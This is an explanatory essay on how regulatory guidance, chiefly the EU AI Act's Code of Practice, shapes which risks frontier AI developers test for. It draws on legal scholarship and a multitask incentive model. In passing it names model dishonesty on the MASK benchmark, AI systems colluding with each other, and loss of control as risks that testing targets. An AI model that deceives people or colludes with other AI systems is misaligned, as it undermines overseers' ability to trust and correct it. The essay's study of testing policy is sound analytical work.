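# How regulatory FAQs and guidance documents shape what AI developers test for

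## What guidance is and how it reaches a developer's test plan

Guidance is a document in which a regulator explains how it interprets a law, or what would satisfy that law, without creating a new legal duty. Its forms include guidelines, templates, circulars and lists of frequently asked questions (FAQs, or Q&A documents). Regulators usually issue FAQs faster and with less consultation than formal guidelines. Agencies that oversee medicines, banks and pollution have issued guidance for decades. Developers of large AI models now have guidance written for them too, much of it from the European Union.

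AI law leaves much to guidance. The EU's AI Act sets the results that companies must achieve and, as the European Commission (the EU's executive) explains, leaves the technical detail to standards and codes of practice, which are easier to adapt. The statute therefore doesn't specify which tests a developer should run before releasing a model. Other people supply that detail, each working from the text the previous one wrote.

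### The AI Act and its timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has two largely separate parts. One sorts AI systems, roughly meaning finished products, by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives four levels: nine banned practices, such as social scoring; high-risk uses, such as software that sorts CVs or scores exams; uses with transparency duties; and everything else. The other part covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT. Some of these are classed as models "with systemic risk" because of their capabilities, which the Act presumes a model has once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises the companies that put these models on the market, which the Act calls "providers".

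The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, written by independent experts appointed by the AI Office, was published on 10 July 2025, and providers' duties began on 2 August. In its Q&A on the Code, the European Commission promised that until 2 August 2026 it would treat companies that had signed but not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Since that date, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

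By contrast, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026 usually called the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules. Its preamble gives the late arrival of technical standards as one of the difficulties. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the rules will now apply from December 2027 to certain high-risk systems and from August 2028 to those built into regulated products. So in the EU, an enforceable duty now backs the guidance for the largest models, but not yet the guidance for hiring software.

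### One duty, from the statute to the test suite

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. The Act defines systemic risk very broadly, covering serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, provided that they stem from the most advanced capabilities and can spread at scale. Article 55 does not list specific tests or set a pass mark.

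A model evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do, tends to do or can be made to do. The simplest kind is a fixed set of questions with known answers, for instance on laboratory methods relevant to making a pathogen. In another kind, testers place the model in a simulated computer network and record whether it can break into a machine. In red-teaming, people try to prompt the model into doing things it would normally refuse. Scores depend heavily on how many attempts the model gets, which tools it has, and whether the testers worked with the public version or one with few guardrails. A reader of the final number may never see these choices. Most evaluations start from a risk that somebody has already named. Open-ended testing has no fixed list of questions and is meant to find behaviour that nobody predicted, so it is harder to schedule and to declare finished.

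The Code of Practice, which is voluntary, is the first document below the statute. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with more than 1,400 participants and three rounds of consultation, so it had far more scrutiny than most guidance gets. Its Safety and Security chapter, the only one of the three that concerns Article 55, turns "systemic risks" into four specified risks for every covered model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a handbook by the AI evaluation organisation METR for laboratory staff, summarises what the Code says about how to test. Evaluators should have enough computing power, enough staff and adequate access to the model, possibly including its internal activations and a minimally guardrailed version. The Code recommends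 at least twenty business days of access before release. Outside evaluators should also take part, unless the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

The Commission's own guidelines on general-purpose models come next. They mainly explain who the rules apply to, setting out when a model counts as general-purpose, when it carries systemic risk, and who its provider is. The guidelines do not bind courts, but they show how the Commission, which has the power to fine, interprets the law.

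Q&A pages carry even less weight. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk compiled one from webinar questions and stakeholders' submissions. In one answer, the Commission explains that the Act has no separate category for AI agents, which take actions as well as producing text, and points providers to specific measures and appendices of the Code that mention autonomy and agentic use. It adds that its thinking on agents is preliminary. A busy reader could easily remember the references without that caveat.

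The text then passes to intermediaries, which are people or tools that translate law or guidance for the companies that must follow it. Law firms summarise it for clients, as Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) did within two months of the Code's publication, and groups such as METR write handbooks. These versions can slightly change the meaning. For example, Kodama and Chen write that the Code's evaluation standards "become enforceable in August 2026". This is a fair warning to engineers, though strictly the Act became enforceable that month, not the Code.

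Suppose a compliance team turns these requirements and recommendations into a spreadsheet. The recommended twenty business days becomes a row with an owner, a deadline and a cell for evidence. CBRN becomes another row, which somebody links to a particular set of biology questions. An engineer receives that row as a ticket, adds the questions to the automated test suite, runs the suite on the new model and attaches the score. None of these steps is careless, but because the engineer works from a ticket, the test suite reflects the full breadth of Article 55 only if someone earlier in the process wrote a row for it or left time for work outside the spreadsheet.

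### Relying on a code and being presumed to conform

Lawyers distinguish two ways in which a document can help a company show that it obeys the Act, and Article 55 uses both.

The stronger one belongs to harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that complies with such a standard gains a *presumption of conformity*, which means it is presumed to meet only the obligations that the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to show why.

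A code of practice gives providers less assurance than a harmonised standard. Until a harmonised standard exists, providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, but Article 55 does not presume that a provider complies because it follows one. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for demonstrating compliance. The AI Office could still in principle conclude that a company had followed the Code and failed to assess a serious systemic risk. That may be unlikely in practice, because the Commission has said that for companies adhering to the Code it will focus enforcement on monitoring that adherence.

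The Code might have gained more force under the Act's original wording (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), which let the Commission approve a code by a formal legal act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The amended Article 56 no longer includes this power. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result, though it may still write common rules if the AI Office finds a code inadequate.

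A company can also decline to sign, as Meta did, and must then show "alternative adequate means of compliance". The European Commission's guidelines suggest that it explain the measures it has taken, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. A company that refuses the Code may therefore end up comparing its testing with it line by line, even though the Commission is legally right that the Code "does not impose obligations".

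California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Those that do not follow their framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The law also requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent.

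### Why companies follow documents that do not bind them

A binding regulation, 21 CFR 10.115, sets out the legal status of guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Good guidance practices* (2019), as the regulation is titled, defines guidance documents as those that describe the agency's interpretation of, or policy on, a regulatory issue, and expressly includes documents about product testing. Guidance is what the FDA calls its "current thinking" and is not binding, so a company may take another approach that satisfies the statute and regulations, and the agency may depart from its own guidance. The regulation also distinguishes more significant documents, such as those that first interpret a law or address complex scientific questions, from those that restate existing practice or make minor changes.

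Drug companies act as if guidance were mandatory. *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), by the legal scholar Nicholas Parrillo, gives the fullest account of why. It draws on interviews with 135 people across eight fields of US regulation. Roughly half worked in industry and a quarter in the agencies; most of the others came from NGOs and unions. Parrillo found them by asking well-connected people for names, then asking the people they named for more. A sample chosen this way is useful for learning how the pressure to follow guidance works, but it is poorly suited to measuring how often companies give in.

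Companies are under the most pressure to follow guidance when they need an agency's approval before selling a product. A former senior FDA official gave Parrillo two rules for getting a drug approved: "first, find out what FDA wants", and second, do it without arguing. An applicant who proposes a different kind of study may hear that this is allowed but "will be a review issue", so the company learns whether the study was acceptable only after paying for it. Pesticide makers run their studies the way the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suggests until they have their registration, but afterwards, an EPA official said, they are in a strong position to decline further requests.

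Banks follow guidance for a different reason, which is that they deal with their regulators repeatedly. Examiners inspect a typical bank about once a year, and the largest banks have examiners on site all year round. No bank can comply with every rule all the time, so each one needs the examiner's goodwill when a mistake turns up. A former senior Federal Reserve official who had advised banks told Parrillo that a client should never answer an examiner with "it was only guidance". Another interviewee guessed that a bank would give up a $10 million or $20 million line of business to avoid antagonising its regulator, but might fight for one worth $100 million.

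Parrillo's third source of pressure is the company's own regulatory affairs and compliance staff, who build careers on good relations with the agency. Coleen Klasmeier, who led an FDA practice at the law firm Sidley Austin, said that regulatory affairs staff see guidance as "the law" whatever the lawyers tell them. The last source is fear of enforcement, which depends on the odds of detection, the cost of a proceeding whatever its outcome, the odds of losing and the size of the penalty. Guidance has little influence where all four sources are weak. One lawyer noted that the US workplace safety agency has so few inspectors that the average employer can expect a visit once in seventy years, and most employers it regulates feel much less pressure to follow its recommendations.

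Several of Parrillo's interviewees thought that companies exaggerate the danger of retaliation. They said that FDA reviewers judge the data and have approved important products from firms in open dispute with the agency. This is a reasonable objection to the fear, but fear still helps explain why companies follow guidance, because a company that wrongly expects retaliation will follow it anyway. Parrillo rejects the common accusation that officials use guidance to coerce companies secretly. Most of the pressure comes from the way legislators designed the regulatory schemes, and it would exist whatever the officials intended.

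Parrillo's interviewees included no AI developers, so how well the findings apply to them has to be judged from how the AI Act works. A provider must notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk but doesn't need approval to release it, so the strongest of the four pressures, the need for approval, is missing. Providers do have a continuing relationship with the regulator. The European Commission warns that companies outside the Code may face more requests for information, and for access to run evaluations, throughout a model's life. Since August 2026, they can also be fined. By Parrillo's reasoning, the Code should affect a large developer strongly, roughly as banking guidance affects a bank, but leave some room to refuse when the stakes for the business are high enough.

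All of this helps explain why listed tests get done. It does not settle what happens to the tests that nobody listed.

### The question and three answers

There are three views on how regulators' guidance about what to test for affects the range of harms that AI developers test for. The first is that guidance narrows testing, because staff, money and attention move to the listed items and away from everything else. The second is that it widens testing, because companies that would have tested little must now cover at least what is on the list. The third is that it mostly changes the documents that companies produce for outsiders, while the testing itself goes on much as before.

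## The view that guidance narrows testing to what it lists

People who hold this view expect managers to respond sensibly to incentives, and do not usually accuse developers of bad faith. In their account, once a regulator says what evidence would satisfy it, managers put their best people on producing that evidence, and after a few years everybody, including the regulator, treats the evidence as if it were safety itself. The argument is older than AI regulation and draws on studies of American employment law and British auditing, and on an economic model whose leading example is teachers' pay.

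### How visible structures come to count as compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act banned discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin but did not clearly define "discrimination". According to *Organizations and Law*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on Edelman's work, employers therefore had to decide what the word meant and measure their own compliance. They could not easily prove that their managers had never passed over a candidate because of race, but they could write an anti-harassment policy and set up a grievance procedure, which outsiders could see.

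Edelman's theory is that managers later came to regard these structures as signs of a well-run, law-abiding organisation, encouraged by legal and personnel journals, which Edelman also studied, and that judges then adopted the same view. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues call this process "legal endogeneity" in *When organizations rule*. The organisations that a law regulates end up shaping what the law means, because courts adopt the organisations' own idea of a compliant employer.

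Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, measured how much this mattered in court. They used logistic regression, which estimates how various factors change the odds of an outcome, on a representative sample of federal employment discrimination opinions from the 35 years after the Act. Employers did much better when judges treated the existence of such structures as evidence of non-discrimination without examining whether they worked. The result fits the theory well, but it is a correlation, and some judges may have cited a company's procedures to support a decision they had reached on other grounds.

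Symbolic compliance refers to structures and documents that signal obedience to a law without achieving its purpose. Such structures can still do some good. For example, a company can use a grievance procedure to get rid of a harasser. According to *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's last major book, one question the theory leaves open is under what conditions symbolic structures might be effective.

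The theory applies readily to AI. A developer can prove that it ran a set of biology questions on a given date, but not that it assessed every serious effect its model might have on society. If the AI Office focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, as the Commission has said it will, a test outside the Code will count for little legally. The legal scholar Ari Waldman makes a similar argument about privacy law.

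The employers Edelman studied, though, built their structures first and judges accepted them later, whereas experts appointed by the AI Office wrote the Code before anyone could enforce the duties behind it. That order gave the regulator a chance to choose structures that work, but it also makes much depend on documents that rank below the statute. Kaminski (2025), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, describes the Act as a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law on the outside and technical standards as the soft belly, and sees dangers in this for both the substance and the legitimacy of the rules.

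### Auditing rewards what leaves a record

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics (LSE), argued in *The Audit Society* (1999) that political demands for accountability had pushed organisations to formalise their performance and make it auditable. Audits impose their own values on the organisations being audited, often with harmful, unintended effects. According to LSE's summary of this research, organisations adopted numerical measures so that somebody could inspect them, and the measures then changed how the organisations worked.

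The anthropologists Cris Shore and Susan Wright describe this happening in British universities. In *Cris Shore and Susan Wright discuss their book, Audit Culture* (2026), they recall constant pressure to attend to whatever the university measured, such as efficiency savings, which pulled them away from the teaching, research and pastoral care they thought mattered professionally. The equivalent displacement in AI testing would be developers doing less unlisted testing because they had moved effort to the tests that guidance lists. The university example rests on the memories of two people who disliked the system.

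Critics of Power's thesis asked what mechanism makes the effects of auditing persist. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) answers with a later model of the audit trail, from *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*. In this model, keeping a trail produces records for an auditor and also shapes what the people keeping it are disposed to do, so a habit of recording can outlast any particular inspection.

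Open-ended testing does badly under such a system. A tester who spends two weeks probing a model without a script and finds nothing alarming has no score to report and no agreed number of attempts to compare the result with. A colleague who ran a benchmark has a percentage, a date and a log file that an auditor can check in minutes.

*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) takes the preference for auditable items a long way by turning the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems into 43 criteria that a computer can check automatically. Vague phrases such as "possible biases" become "declared, auditable numbers", and bias in how a system frames its answers becomes eight measurable quantities that stand in for the harm itself. Paul and Nandy present this as an advantage, and it probably is one for a company that would otherwise have checked nothing. Someone who holds the narrowing view would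 worry that companies won't test for forms of framing bias that the eight measures miss.

Displacement differs from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people aim at it. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that developers tune until different demographic groups receive favourable decisions at equal rates, although it still discriminates through stand-ins for the protected trait. In that case, the listed test is no longer informative. Displacement can occur even when every listed test remains excellent, because the loss comes from other testing that developers didn't do.

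### Who says this about AI

Kristina Khutsishvili, a researcher in AI ethics at Cambridge, made the argument in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* (2025), two months after the Code appeared. Khutsishvili objects that the Act treats systemic risk mainly as a technical property of a model. Regulation built on that idea "will default to technical compliance measures" and overlook the institutions and settings that determine whether harm occurs. Bureaucracies need fixed categories, and these may be set before researchers understand the technology. Khutsishvili based this prediction on the text of the law and Max Weber's theory of bureaucracy, almost a year before the Commission could fine anyone.

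Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the AI Act ties systemic risk too closely to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and so misses harms from interactions between many AI agents, discrimination at scale and large-scale hallucination (a model's confident false statements). A smaller model could cause any of these if enough institutions relied on it. They think the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms, identifies systemic risk better. That law lists four broad categories of risk, including effects on fundamental rights and on elections, so their objection is not to lists as such. A broad, open-ended list can evidently cover more than an abstract definition.

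A test can also cover only part of a listed risk. The risks in the Code include a model's ability to carry out AI research autonomously and its tendency to collude with other AI systems. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) describes a fundamental mismatch between what existing benchmarks measure and what the EU's rules require. A team in a hurry may use whatever benchmark is available. The same paper cites research finding that general capability often explains high scores on safety benchmarks, in which case the team would have a result for the listed risk but little evidence about safety.

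The most direct testimony comes from inside a developer, though it concerns the company's own policy rather than a regulator's guidance. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a safety framework, a published document in which a developer states which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped invent such policies and led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's, explained the changes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky thought some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. To meet one security standard, staff concentrated on a handful of measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems, which make a model harder to steal. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic may therefore have underinvested in the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect against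 all sorts of attack.

Karnofsky's testimony calls for some caution because he was defending a decision to loosen commitments. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, agreed that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company will not keep, but feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The testimony is also about protecting models rather than testing them, but it closely describes the mechanism, in which a company concentrates on reaching a named target and may neglect related work.

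### A model of divided effort

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, set out the economics behind this view by considering a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favor of the basic skills in the exam. Standard models of incentives included only one task, so a larger reward simply produced more effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom added more tasks so that their model could represent what the opponents feared.

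A small version of their model fits AI testing. A safety team chooses how much effort to put into listed tests, a₁, and into unlisted investigation, a₂. It cares about both and values a unit of either at b. Guidance adds a reward, w, for each unit of listed work, because that work also keeps the regulator satisfied. The cost of the team's effort is:

½(a₁² + a₂²) + k·a₁·a₂

The squared terms make each additional unit cost more than the one before. The last term links the two kinds of work, so more listed testing raises the cost of further unlisted investigation if k is positive and lowers it if k is negative. Holmstrom and Milgrom call k the cross-partial derivative of the cost function.

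The team chooses a₁ and a₂ to make its total benefit minus its cost as large as possible:

b(a₁ + a₂) + w·a₁ − ½(a₁² + a₂²) − k·a₁·a₂

It should keep adding each kind of work until the benefit of a little more equals the cost of a little more, which gives one equation for each:

Listed work: b + w = a₁ + k·a₂

Unlisted work: b = a₂ + k·a₁

The second equation says that a₂ = b − k·a₁. Putting this into the first and rearranging gives:

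a₁ = b/(1 + k) + w/(1 − k²)

a₂ = b/(1 + k) − k·w/(1 − k²)

These solutions hold for k between −1 and 1, as long as neither amount of effort is negative. With b = 1, raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 has the following effects.

| k | Listed work, a₁ | Unlisted work, a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 → 1.33 | 0.67 → 0.33 |
| 0 | 1.00 → 1.50 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| −0.2 | 1.25 → 1.77 | 1.25 → 1.35 |

The reward always increases listed work. Its effect on unlisted work depends only on k. The team does less of it if k is positive, the same amount if k is zero, and more if k is negative. So a dispute about whether guidance narrows testing is largely about the sign and size of k.

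Total effort rises in every row. When k is 0.5, it goes from 1.33 to 1.67, even though unlisted work has halved. A developer could therefore truthfully report that it does more safety testing than ever, even as it looks for a narrower range of harms. Detecting displacement requires counting the unlisted work separately.

Stronger incentives make the effect worse. With k at 0.5, a reward of 1 eliminates unlisted work altogether. As k approaches 1, the two kinds of work become perfect substitutes, and even a tiny reward has the same result. Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate that extreme with a homeowner who can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder pays attention to detail. If attention to detail is essential and competes fully with speed, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality.

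Guidance often sets a minimum rather than a reward that grows with effort, but the arithmetic is similar. If the team must do at least 1.33 units of listed work and k is 0.5, it will choose 1 − 0.5 × 1.33, or 0.33, units of unlisted work, the same as before. A minimum of 0.67 or less changes nothing, because the team was already doing 0.67 units of listed work.

### What makes k positive or negative

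In a real company, k depends on what the two kinds of testing share. If the same few specialists write the listed biology tests and look for unexpected behaviour, time they spend on one is time they can't spend on the other. The same goes for computing power and for time before a release, when a team may have only a few weeks with the finished model. Sharing any of these raises k.

Testing for what the guidance lists can also make it easier to test for other things. A company that builds software to test agents for cyber offence in a simulated network can also use it to watch for unlisted behaviour. Once the company has made a version of the model with few guardrails, all its testers can use it. A legal duty may also help a safety team get a bigger budget, some of which it can spend as it chooses.

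Karnofsky's account contains evidence of both kinds. The fear of underinvestment in ordinary security implies a positive k. Karnofsky also says that the policy led Anthropic to build up its security capacity more aggressively, and that making models resist jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) for dangerous biological and chemical uses developed "muscles" that will help against other kinds of misuse. These are reasons to think k was negative for some of the work, so a single value probably doesn't describe a whole company.

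How strongly open-ended testing competes with the testing that guidance lists probably also changes over time. A developer cannot hire and train another virologist in the month before a release, so the two compete sharply then, but over two years it can recruit. It can also reorganise. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, so that rewarding the first does not draw effort away from the second. A developer with a separate team for open-ended testing would have less to fear from guidance, provided that the compliance team could not take its computing power. The FDA's long experience with software validation is one of the few places to look for evidence of how strongly the two kinds of testing compete in practice.

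### Two assumptions behind the argument

The narrowing view assumes that developers would do unlisted work without guidance. Holmstrom and Milgrom state a similar assumption in a footnote, that teachers are motivated to teach some higher-order thinking without extra pay. A safety team that places no value on unlisted investigation does none before or after the guidance arrives. With k still at 0.5, its listed work rises from 1 to 1.5 without displacing any unlisted work.

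So displacement is a danger mainly at the more conscientious developers, because they do work that the guidance doesn't list. Even at these developers, good intentions may not have been enough to get some important work done. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have reached its present resistance to jailbreaks, in the areas the policy targeted, without something very much like the policy. Many teams had to cooperate, and several had other priorities. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result justified all the effort, but Anthropic would apparently have made less effort without a written target.

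If developers do little work that guidance doesn't list, that doesn't prove guidance displaced anything. Burnat and Davidson (2026) describe another possible explanation in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*. In their model, an AI vendor chooses how auditable to make its product and how much to spend on reducing harm. The vendor provides only the minimum auditability that customers require. It also reduces harm by less than would be best for society, because customers who find it hard to switch suppliers have little reason to monitor the vendor, and the regulator can punish only what someone can prove. In a numerical example, the best level of mitigation for society is 0.6, but a vendor with locked-in customers and no independent auditors chooses 0.23.

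Auditability does not displace mitigation in Burnat and Davidson's model, although the result looks like narrowing from outside because the paperwork is in order and too little is happening behind it. The model gives auditability and mitigation separate costs with no term linking them, which amounts to setting k at zero. Raising the minimum level of auditability even leads the vendor to reduce harm somewhat more, because violations become easier to prove. The model is purely theoretical, with no data from real vendors, but it shows that finding good documentation alongside poor safety work is not enough to establish displacement. A critic also needs evidence of what the developer was doing before, or would otherwise have done.

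The other assumption is that the listed work is worth less than the work it replaces. In the model with k at 0.5, the team gains two units of listed work for every unit of unlisted work it gives up, so the exchange reduces the total value of the testing only if a unit of unlisted work is worth more than two units of listed work. In general, it has to be worth more than 1/k units, so the less the two kinds of work compete, the more unlisted work must be worth relative to listed work for guidance to do net damage.

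That condition is hard to meet for a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, because the harm is enormous and a regulator has good reason to insist that everyone checks for it. But the simple model unrealistically gives every unit of work the same value. The first careful biology evaluation of a new model may be worth a great deal, while the fifth variation on it may add very little, especially if the first four gave the same answer. A first week spent on behaviour that nobody has examined could reveal almost anything, or nothing. The argument that guidance narrows testing is strongest where guidance keeps developers refining tests from which they no longer learn much.

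Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward accounts for this. With the cost function used here and perfectly accurate measurement, it reduces to B₁ − k·B₂, where B₁ and B₂ are the public benefits of an extra unit of listed and unlisted work, beyond what the team already considers. If both are 1 and k is 0.5, the regulator should set the reward at 0.5, half of what it would choose if the two kinds of work did not compete. If Hacker and colleagues are right that discrimination at scale and mass hallucination can destabilise institutions, B₂ is large, and the regulator should put less pressure on developers to run the listed tests unless it can also reward the unlisted work.

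## The view that guidance raises the minimum and widens testing

Guidance can displace testing only at a company that was already testing for things the guidance leaves out. People who think guidance widens testing doubt that there are many such companies. They expect that without a list of risks, most companies would test very little, or test whatever is convenient.

The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter hold something close to this view. In a July 2025 statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world and a possible starting point for global standards. They were judging their own work, but most of the statement concerns what the Commission still had to do before the chapter could succeed. They drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers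 and wanted the Commission to keep its scope that narrow, because estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. With that scope, a careless company some way behind the most advanced ones would not have to meet this minimum.

### What companies choose when the duty is vague

Article 55 tells providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that it is unclear what this means in practice. One company might take it to mean months of work with outside specialists, while another might run a public benchmark and publish the score. If neither has clearly broken the law, the second has saved a lot of money, and the least careful company in effect decides what the duty means. The Code removes some of that freedom, since a signatory can't decide that cyber offence is outside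 its remit.

In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk given a month after the Code was published, Siméon Campos (2025) said companies had cherry-picked which risks to cover. Campos founded SaferAI, which rates developers' safety frameworks. Some of those frameworks covered persuasion and others didn't, and the same was true of cyberattacks. No company was ahead on everything.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) shows that the twelve frameworks companies had published varied in which of nine elements they included. All twelve described safeguards for deployed models, but only nine set capability thresholds, and seven committed to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing so that the results would not understate the danger. The frameworks from six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42) had all nine elements, while Cohere's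 had four.

The frameworks also covered different risks. Nearly all named biological or chemical weapons, but only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's named manipulation. DeepMind's was the only one with a clear counterpart to each of the Code's four specified risks. Cohere and NVIDIA included unlawful discrimination, which is not one of the four.

METR's comparison necessarily leaves out companies that had published nothing. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compared the frameworks of eight companies with the Code's measures. It found no published framework at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. A framework is a statement of intent, so neither comparison shows how much testing anyone did. But CSET cites a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked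 to large-scale risks, such as bioterrorism, so there was clearly room for a minimum to add testing.

Naming a risk does not settle how strict a company has to be about it. The Code calls for measurable thresholds, but most thresholds in the November comparison were described in words. xAI did use numbers. The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI's limit for loss of control was a dishonesty rate below 50% on the MASK benchmark, so a model that was dishonest 49% of the time would have passed. xAI published this limit on 20 August 2025, after signing the Safety and Security chapter.

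CSET answers that a limit fixed in advance at least prevents a company from relaxing its standards when it wants to release a model. This provides some protection, but companies can rewrite their frameworks. According to Campos, Anthropic removed insider threats from one of its security standards ten days before it released Claude Opus 4. Signatories of the Code can still make such changes, though they must now keep a changelog explaining how and why.

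### What the Code adds for companies that already test

One objection is that the Code mostly records what leading companies already did. If so, it might improve testing at companies that lag behind without changing what the leaders do, or it might even give the leaders a reason to do no more.

The objection is right about some parts of the Code. Campos reviewed each commitment and considered evaluations one of the areas where companies were already most advanced. The procedure for deciding whether a risk is acceptable would also change little. Campos saw more novelty in written scenarios of how a harm might occur, which only Meta had published, and in numerical estimates of how likely it was. Companies would also have to make an executive responsible for each risk and report serious incidents. Much of this concerns how a company manages risk rather than what it tests, so CSET's description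 of the Code as going "far beyond current industry practices" is probably truer of the chapter as a whole than of the part about evaluations.

Even so, the Code called for changes in testing. Campos expected companies to run their evaluations before release more consistently. Google had released Gemini 2.5 well before its system card, the document that reports a model's test results, so outsiders could not tell whether it had run the tests first. Companies also rarely reported any open-ended testing, which the Code requires. Because no company did everything, a minimum assembled from the best practices of several companies requires each of them to do more. In METR's comparison, six frameworks already had all nine elements, most of which are procedures, but only one covered all four risks. This suggests that much of the leading companies' new work would come from the list of risks.

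Campos expected the Code to do more for the best companies than for the worst. The worst, Campos thought, would do as little as they could get away with, and the EU alone would struggle to stop them. The best were inconsistent, and once one of them had developed a better method, the others could adopt it. This prediction came from an advocate of the Code whose organisation works on two of the techniques that Campos thought the Code would promote.

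The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, offers a possible example of stopping at the minimum. It found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model the Index examined. These trials compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help, and give more direct evidence of danger than a set of questions. Anthropic had run two for Claude Opus 4.6 but relied on expert red-teaming and tests of the model alone for its successor, Opus 4.7. The Code gives uplift studies only as an example of a suitable method, so a signatory can leave them out. There is no evidence that the Code caused this omission, and Anthropic may have thought that a new trial would add little for a model so similar to the last one.

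### A reason to give safety teams more resources

Safety teams compete with product teams for engineers and computing power. In Campos's experience, companies usually put other work ahead of safety, though not because they hate it, and regulation raises its priority. Companies that signed voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023 set up addresses for reporting vulnerabilities, but Campos recalled that somebody later tested these addresses and found that almost none of the companies were fixing the problems. A named test, a deadline and a possible fine put a safety team in a stronger position than a pledge alone.

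Company representatives told Campos that the Code was a much higher priority for them than any voluntary commitment, including those made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. METR's figures fit this account. Twenty companies had joined the Seoul commitments, which included publishing a safety framework, but only twelve frameworks existed by December 2025, so at least eight companies had not kept that promise.

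However, the representatives' remarks are second-hand, and high-priority work does not always get new funding. A company could meet the Code's requirements by moving its only virologist off open-ended work, which is the case of positive k in the multitask model. Karnofsky's account of jailbreak resistance at Anthropic is better evidence of what a written target can achieve, although that target came from the company's own policy.

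The Code may also give outside evaluators more leverage. Campos observed that these evaluators ask developers for little and criticise them cautiously, because a developer can stop working with them. A developer that needs an outside evaluation to satisfy the AI Office is less free to drop an evaluator. This could widen testing even if the developer's own safety team gained nothing, since outsiders may look for different problems.

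### Making results comparable

Different companies' test results are currently hard to compare. The 2026 index describes how several companies tested their models on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI reported success within twelve attempts. Meta reported success rates for one to thirty attempts and allowed up to a hundred answer submissions per challenge. A model could therefore score higher because it is more dangerous or only because its test allowed more tries.

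Signatories of the Code already have to give the AI Office a report on each covered model. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (2026), Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposes that every report include a standard summary stating which version was tested, what access the evaluators had, how they drew out the model's abilities, which statistical tests they used and which hazards they assessed. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether the evaluation was good enough without ordering another. Developers would prepare one set of documents instead of five, and companies around the world might adopt the EU's requirements because this would be cheaper than satisfying each country separately.

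CSET gives another reason to expect effects outside Europe. The largest models cost so much to train that companies are unlikely to build a separate one for the EU, so tests done for the AI Office will usually cover the same model everybody else uses. Christoph accepts that the economic argument has limits, since countries that want to build their own AI industries may prefer their own evaluation systems even if those cost more.

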